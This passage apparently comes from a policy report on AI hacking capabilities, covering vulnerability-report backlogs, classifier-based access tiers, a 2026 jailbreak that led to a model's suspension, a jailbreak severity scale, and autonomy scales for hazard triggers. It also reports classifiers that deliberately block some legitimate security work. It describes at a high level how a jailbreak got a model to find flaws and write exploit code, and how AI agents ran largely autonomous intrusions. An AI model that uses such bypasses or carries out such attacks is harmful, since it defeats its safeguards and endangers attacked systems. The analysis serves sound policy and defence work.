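Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws itself and publishes a running count of what happens to them. The table compares the May count, as quoted on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026), with the November count (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
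| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check will be false alarms.

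An even longer queue forms before the reporting stage. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, judging 94% of those to be real. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports.

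Critics have used these figures to question the whole project. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His denial is too strong, but Epoch AI's review found much less evidence of a leap in discovery than in exploitation.

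Garrity (2026), who works for the vulnerability data seller VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after about five months in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. The ledger also listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Garrity doubts that over 90% of the findings are real, partly because Anthropic had withdrawn more entries than maintainers had fixed. That comparison is weak evidence, since withdrawing a report takes much less time than fixing a flaw.

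Garrity's most useful finding for hazard triggers is that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws, or fixing them by accident, while the flaws waited in Anthropic's queue, and attackers could find them too.

The backlog weakens the common argument that restricting discovery hinders defence. If volunteers can't keep up with the flaws they already know about, giving more people a better tool for finding flaws won't make their software much safer. The argument is still strong for companies that can repair their own code quickly, as Mozilla did.

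### Strong models with restricted access

AI companies now try to give defenders the benefit of strong models without giving it to everyone. Fable 5 relies on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading security software, stealing data | Block everything |
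| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes |

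Vulnerability discovery falls into one of two classes, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. Nobody knows the difficulty before the search, so a classifier given only "check this code for bugs" cannot reliably assign the request to the right class. Anthropic therefore blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

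When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic's apps tell the user and pass the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Heloir Yan's *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default and have to write code to handle it. Opus 4.8 is a sensible substitute because it is weaker than Mythos 5 mainly at exploiting flaws, so a defender loses much less from the switch than an attacker does. But Opus 4.8's own safeguards may also block the request.

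People who need more can apply to be vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access since October:

- **Defense Access** covers checking and confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** adds exploit development and authorised penetration testing. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
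- **Specialized Access** is for testing critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target time.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue level for most defensive work and a Red level for advanced testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and Blue doesn't relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent bug hunter can therefore get Anthropic's best hacking model with fewer blocks on defensive work, but can't normally get the same from OpenAI.

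Another approach is to give people the model's results without letting them instruct it. Since August, Claude Security has run its scans on Mythos 5 and returned a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because the user can't ask for an exploit. But a list of unknown flaws is still useful to an attacker. Anthropic says the tool is for code the customer owns, which is hard to enforce for open-source software because anybody can copy it.

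### What do the restrictions cost defenders?

Anthropic says that Fable 5 switches to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen in 2% of its benchmark run. Most people who use Fable 5 aren't doing security work, so the relevant rate, among people who look for vulnerabilities, must be much higher. Neither figure measures how many flaws went unrepaired because a classifier blocked somebody.

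The complaints are easier to document. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might block some legitimate security work. Anthropic also acknowledges that many users found the safeguards too broad. The Decoder gives a typical case in which an ordinary filter blocks a researcher who has to reproduce a known vulnerability to patch it.

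Vetting can quickly restore access for defenders who qualify. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But a restricted programme also leaves the developer to choose which defenders matter. Organisations lobbied Anthropic for Mythos Preview for two months before the company extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. IAPS noted in April that Glasswing seemed to leave out the main makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell, whose customers are among the slowest to patch.

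### The June 2026 suspension

The most disruptive dispute about vulnerability discovery began three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, when the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the country. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

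A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used its powers over exports, which the US had never before used to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

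The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS writes that the administration acted after Anthropic failed to fix the problem and disable access immediately. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other models could find them. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Eight models, including the small Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration.

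If those tests are right, the suspension denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government reasonably worried that a trick that worked on easy flaws might work on harder ones, and it had to decide before anyone had done the comparison. But the order took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who were using it for defence, though they could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, which the order didn't cover.

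The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier is stricter than the one defenders had before the incident, and it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Judging a discovery by what others can find

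Anthropic soon published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, developed with Glasswing partners, so that companies and governments would have a shared way to judge the next one. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers add up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
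- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

A jailbreak that scores zero on whether it goes beyond existing tools is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Reviewers can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. One of Anthropic's examples at the top of the scale is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The jailbreak in the Amazon report would presumably be CJS-0, because by Anthropic's account every model tested could do the same.

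Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a component that huge numbers of programs use to log their activity. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe, because it would have given the attacker a way into millions of machines. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

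A fixed list of flaws is a poor way to define a discovery trigger, because a model that finds one of them may be dangerous one year and unremarkable the next. The developer has to keep comparing the model with what is already available.

The comparison can mislead, though, because other tools may be able to find a flaw that nobody has found yet. Suppose ten public models could have discovered Log4Shell in 2021, but nobody had thought to try them on Log4j. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw would score low on how far it went beyond existing tools, yet machines running Log4j would still be open to attack. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise the rating for a critical flaw in widely used software, but its example is a flaw that is difficult to discover, which Log4Shell wouldn't be in this scenario.

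CNAS had proposed a different scale a few days earlier. Like Anthropic's, it rates a jailbreak by how widely it works, how dangerous the results are and how many people could use it. It also covers whether the jailbreak works only for a single answer or throughout a long autonomous task, which would matter more to someone attempting a whole attack. CNAS wants the government to run the assessment, whereas Anthropic wrote the scale that would be applied to its own models.

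### Should discovery count towards a trigger?

The most permissive option is to leave discovery out entirely, so that it neither meets a trigger nor is filtered. Anthropic notes that the security community and the US government have long believed that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws does more good than harm. Models that are good at finding flaws are also already common. The best objection is that discovery creates a backlog, because maintainers have to check each report, write a fix and persuade people to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. If a criminal group could run the search that gave Anthropic 37,966 possible flaws, it wouldn't have to wait for anyone to review them all.

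A developer could instead keep discovery as a trigger and control who has access. This is close to current practice for flaws that other models can't find, and it lets Mozilla use a model that criminals can't. But it gains only the four or five months that downloadable models need to catch up, and after that the restriction mainly affects people who obey it. A company that fixes hundreds of flaws in one release can make good use of those months, but a volunteer project with a four-year queue benefits much less unless somebody also pays for people to check and repair the flaws. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security might help, but the credits pay for computing time, and these projects are mostly short of people to do the work.

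The remaining option is to attach the trigger to exploitation and treat discovery as supporting evidence. Exploitation separated the models of 2026 much more clearly than discovery did, and most defenders need it less. The best objection is that a state's hacking team may have plenty of exploit writers but too few unknown flaws for them to exploit, which a model that only finds flaws would supply. Attackers could also pass one model's discoveries to another model that writes exploits.

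This objection is serious, but it applies mainly to flaws that public models can't find. A developer could address it by setting the trigger on exploitation, limiting its strongest discovery ability to vetted users, and leaving ordinary bug-finding open to everyone. The vetted users would also need some ability to write exploits to confirm which flaws are real, because defenders are furthest behind on checking reports.

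## Would graded levels of autonomy work better than one line?

A graded scale would record progress that a single line misses, and a developer could use it to add safeguards in stages. The developer would still need a line for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights. Most published scales grade how much freedom people give a system, which is a poor guide to what the model inside it could do alone.

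### Scales of freedom

Engineers graded automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. The car industry's levels of driving automation (SAE J3016) show that such a scale can also support regulation.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapted the levels of driving automation to hacking tools. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, used a shorter scale for security systems in general. *AI Malware*, a blog post by the security company Recorded Future, grades how attackers use AI. Two general scales can also describe a cyberattack. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades the user's role. The OECD grades the part people played in the system's action, and *Whose Risks Count?*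 (2026) applies the OECD levels to AI incidents.

| Scale | Levels, from least to most autonomous |
|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches | 0: no tools. 1: tools, with a person making every decision. 2: AI suggests and a person acts. 3: AI runs attacks in well-defined scenarios. 4: AI does nearly the whole job, with some oversight. 5: AI does everything, in all conditions |
| Shahriar and colleagues | 0: recommends only. 1: assists an operator. 2: does parts of the job and asks for approval at critical points. 3: works from start to finish with minimal or no human intervention |
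| Recorded Future | 1: experiments. 2: AI helps with routine tasks. 3: AI acts within the attack. 4: AI plans and acts, with a person involved. 5: AI runs whole campaigns without oversight |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer |
| OECD | A person acts with the system as a tool, approves each action, monitors and can intervene, or has no chance to intervene |

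Ratings of the same field differ widely between these scales. Shahriar and colleagues put 39 of 47 offensive systems at their top level. Mayoral-Vilches put none at Level 5 in 2025, and *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) still placed current systems at Levels 3–4 in September 2026. Much of the difference comes from how each scale defines its top level. Shahriar and colleagues allow minimal human intervention at that level, while Mayoral-Vilches rules out Level 5 if a person can veto anything, even in a later review.

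Mayoral-Vilches's scale is also better suited to rating defensive systems than attacking ones. To move from Level 3 to Level 4, a system has to deal with the flaws it finds as well as exploit them. An AI agent that encrypted the freight company's dispatch system without any help would not need to repair anything, so it might never be rated above Level 3.

A bigger problem for hazard triggers is that a system's level can depend on a company's rules. Mayoral-Vilches gives the example of XBOW, an AI penetration tester. Its developers reviewed its findings before submitting them to the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, partly because HackerOne required it. That review kept XBOW below Level 5, whether or not XBOW needed the help. The penetration-testing systems of September 2026 were likewise at Levels 3–4 because people had to review their findings. By then, OpenAI's models had already broken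 into Hugging Face with nobody directing them.

Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that a Level 1 assistant and a Level 3 agent can run on the same model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* goes further and treats autonomy as a developer's design decision, separate from capability. A trigger based on autonomy levels should therefore use the highest level at which a model still succeeds, whatever level its developer chose for the product.

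### Scales of progress

Other scales leave out permission and measure how far a model gets. AISI counts the steps a model completes on its cyber ranges, which shows improvement long before the model finishes a range. Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index gives each model two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled software and one for progress through an attack, from initial access to full control of a network. In the October 2026 update, the best attack score for a Chinese model rose from 47 to 70, compared with an American high of 86. A trigger that required full control of the network might have shown no change.

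Booz Allen then averages the two scores, which loses the information that matters most for choosing a unit. If the bug-finding model scored 90 for research and 10 for attacks, and the network-roaming model scored the reverse, both would average 50.

A scale can also measure how much human work a model replaces. AISI's time horizon does this for single tasks. RAND, a US research organisation, sorts whole operations into five categories by the attacker's resources. The lowest is one person with $1,000 and a few days, the third is up to ten people with $1 million, and the highest is up to 1,000 people with $1 billion. Anthropic estimated that the 2025 espionage campaign would have needed about ten people without AI, which puts it in the third category by headcount. But headcount measures the size of an operation rather than the model's autonomy, since a model that replaces nine of the ten people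 could still depend entirely on the tenth.

ExploitBench is probably the best scale available for a single skill. Lee and Brumley arranged its 16 markers in five tiers and designed each tier to enable the next. Programs check the results, so testers don't have to argue about what a model achieved.

Even this scale doesn't reliably measure whether a model can combine skills. A model keeps credit for every marker it reaches during a run, even if its later attempts don't reproduce it. It can therefore earn several markers with separate pieces of code that it never joins. Only the top marker, which requires the model to run its own code, shows that the pieces work together.

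Whole attacks are harder to rank, because real intruders rearrange the stages or skip some. The number of completed steps is therefore meaningful only for a particular network, and two models that each complete 22 steps on different ranges may not be equally dangerous.

### How much did the person contribute?

There are at least three ways to measure human involvement, and they give different answers for the 2025 campaign. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, so the operation looks nearly autonomous by either share of work or number of decisions. By the importance of those decisions, people were in charge throughout, because the decisions included whom to attack, whether to break in and what to steal. Guru and colleagues add that a person directed the final download of the data.

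The same conflict between measures appears among ordinary users of AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, because they had switched from approving actions in advance to monitoring them. They would therefore rank as giving Claude more freedom on a scale based on approvals, but less on one based on interruptions.

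According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), most disputes about human oversight are about the distinction between approving each action and setting limits in advance. Its five-level scale puts these on separate levels, which seems right. The two kinds of oversight are also easy to tell apart in a record of what happened.

Approvals and interruptions don't show whether the model needed the person. A tester could find out by replacing the person with a program that approves everything. Suppose an attack succeeds in 60% of runs when an expert reviews the model's work. If it still succeeds in 55% of runs with automatic approval, the expert mostly served as a check on the model, and an attacker could do without one. If success falls to 5%, the expert was supplying an ability that the model lacked. The published record of the 2025 campaign isn't enough to tell which case applies there.

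Incident records have a related weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) grades autonomy by the authority a system used in the event, not the maximum its maker advertises. That is sensible for a historical record, but a hazard trigger needs to reflect what a system can do, and the grade gives only a minimum for that. Anthropic concluded from its Claude Code data that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

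### Scoring the attacker

Guru and colleagues took another approach and graded the people misusing Claude. Their AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, runs from 0 to 100 and adds three parts:

- **Threat, up to 35 points:** the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, along with other intelligence about them.
- **Model contribution, up to 35 points:** how far the model can enable the harm, with more points for interfaces that can automate actions.
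- **Impact, up to 30 points:** the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, because an attack that lacks one of them will fail. In Guru and colleagues' example, an inexperienced user accidentally gets a model to write an exploit that can spread by itself. Adding zero points for threat, 35 for the model's contribution and, say, 20 for potential impact gives a score of 55. Multiplying them would give zero and hide a case that Anthropic wants its staff to see. However, because the points are added, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

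A graded score can show a trend that a count of autonomous attacks would miss. In the year that Guru and colleagues studied, the share of banned accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The attackers' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score.

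ARiES wouldn't work as a hazard trigger, though. A developer has to decide on safeguards before release, when there is no attacker whose intent or impact it could score. The 2025 campaign also already scored 100, the maximum, so an identical campaign without human operators could score no higher.

### Autonomy and target hardness on one grid

Autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger. In a study of agents, Anthropic scored the autonomy and risk of actions separately, each from 1 to 10. Routine monitoring of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Planting hidden code to steal access keys also scored 8.0 for autonomy but 6.0 for risk, although Anthropic suspects that many such cases were tests.

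For hacking, how hard the target is to attack is a more useful second axis, because many triggers already mention it. The grid below places four results on both axes and gives the scope of each attack, since breaking one program is different from taking over a network.

| | Weakly protected | Strong technical defences | Strong defences, with people responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People make a few key decisions** | – | 2025 espionage campaign (whole operations) | – |
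| **People only set the goal** | "The Last Ones" (whole network, starting inside) | Astra's browser exploit (one program); Zero Energy (whole network) | – |

The campaign's column is a guess, because Anthropic didn't publish the victims' defences and the attackers only needed to breach the weakest few of about thirty targets. Large technology companies and government agencies usually have better protection than "The Last Ones", but some of the victims could belong in the first column. Others may have had security teams that failed to respond in time.

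A single line could be set at taking over, without human help, a network with strong technical defences. Only Zero Energy meets it. The campaign doesn't meet it because people made key decisions, a model that completes only "The Last Ones" doesn't because the network was easy, and the browser exploit doesn't because it covers one program. All three get the same "not met" result, although each would need a different change to meet the line. If the line is set at exploiting hardened software instead, the browser exploit meets it, but completing "The Last Ones" doesn't show whether a model can do so.

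The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described the campaign as 80–90% automated but noted that nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. A yes-or-no trigger for end-to-end attacks would have left out how much of the campaign was automated.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) draws a similar line. It defines an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that selects its own targets and actions under a state's authority, without real-time human approval of each engagement. It excludes three incidents because people authorised each action. That rule may be right for classifying weapons, but it would be a poor measure of how close attackers were to building one.

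A single ladder of levels would lose some of this information too. Completing "The Last Ones" ranks above the espionage campaign on autonomy, even though the first was an exercise on an undefended simulation and the second reached government agencies. The order is probably reversed on hardness. Combining the two scales would mean deciding how much human help is worth one step in hardness, and nobody has the data to do that. It would be better to report each case's position on the grid and attach safeguards to regions of the grid.

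### Has anyone adopted such a scale?

None of the cyber triggers described earlier, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, is a graded scale of autonomy. Several companies have levels, but they grade other things. Microsoft's four levels, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, mostly grade how much a model helps attackers of different skill. Anthropic's two tiers differ in autonomy, novelty and persistence all at once, so a model that improves in only one of them stays in the same tier.

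The OECD levels come from an official body, but they classify AI systems in general and don't require developers to do anything. In January 2026, Reavis, the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, was still asking in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* whether AI agents needed a taxonomy of autonomy levels. In June, Guru and colleagues reported that Anthropic was discussing with MITRE how to fill the gaps in the ATT&CK catalogue. Filling them would give testers shared terms for autonomy but no levels.

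### Would levels just create more lines?

Graded levels could work better than one line because each boundary can matter less. Safeguards would still have to start somewhere, and a scale with five levels has four boundaries to set. If a model can complete attacks only on weak networks, its developer might monitor long sessions more closely. If it can also exploit hardened software, the developer could limit exploit writing to vetted users, and if it can take over a well-protected network alone, the developer could also tighten security during development. Placing a model one level too low would then leave out one safeguard instead of all of them.

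*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes something similar for organisations that use AI agents. Its five levels of autonomy run from "hands on" to "mind off", and each step up requires stronger justification and safeguards. An organisation can keep a very capable agent at a low level. A developer could likewise limit autonomy for customers who use a model through its servers, but criminals running a downloaded model would choose their own level.

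Adding levels also adds boundaries to argue over. On Shahriar and colleagues' scale, the 2025 campaign could be at Level 2, because people approved critical steps, or at Level 3, because they intervened very little. Recorded Future put it at Level 4 of 5 because people still did 10% of the work, which leaves open how it would classify an attack in which they did 1%. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) cites a 2013 argument that discrete levels are meaningless at best and dangerous at worst, but defends them as necessary for comparing systems.

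Clear rules would settle some of these arguments. *Whose Risks Count?* specifies that a person counts as approving an action only if they review each case, that an automatic check doesn't count as a person, and that the victim never counts as the human in the loop. It also has an "unknown" category, which would suit much of the evidence about real attacks. These rules won't stop developers from preferring the lower of two plausible levels, so developers should have to use the higher level unless they can rule it out.

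Testers can also disagree when the rules are clear. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* ran the downloadable model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 21 ExploitBench tasks. It scored 32.4% when each run ended the first time the model stopped, and 53.3% when the software told it to continue and summarised its earlier work. It reached 67.0% when the software also restarted it after repeated stops and treated its claims that something was impossible as unproven. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on the same tasks with a much shorter limit, so MiMo could rank below or above it depending on the tester's setup. A single line has this problem too, but a scale has more boundaries where the setup could change the result. Using the best verified score would help reduce these disagreements.

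The remaining objection is cost. A full grid of three levels of autonomy and three of hardness, with ten attempts per cell, would take 90 runs. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $429, so 90 runs at that price would cost about $39,000, which is trivial for a large developer. Building the networks and finding experts to play the attackers and defenders would cost far more.

If success on a hard cell guaranteed success on every easier one, testers could find the boundary by testing at most five of the nine cells. But difficulty doesn't always follow a consistent order. Mythos Preview completed the industrial range "Cooling Tower", but Opus 5 did not, even though it did at least as well on "The Last Ones". A developer that skips cells should therefore still test a few that it expects the model to pass.

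The case for graded levels is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can't adjust its safeguards afterwards, so it has to choose one boundary beyond which it won't publish.
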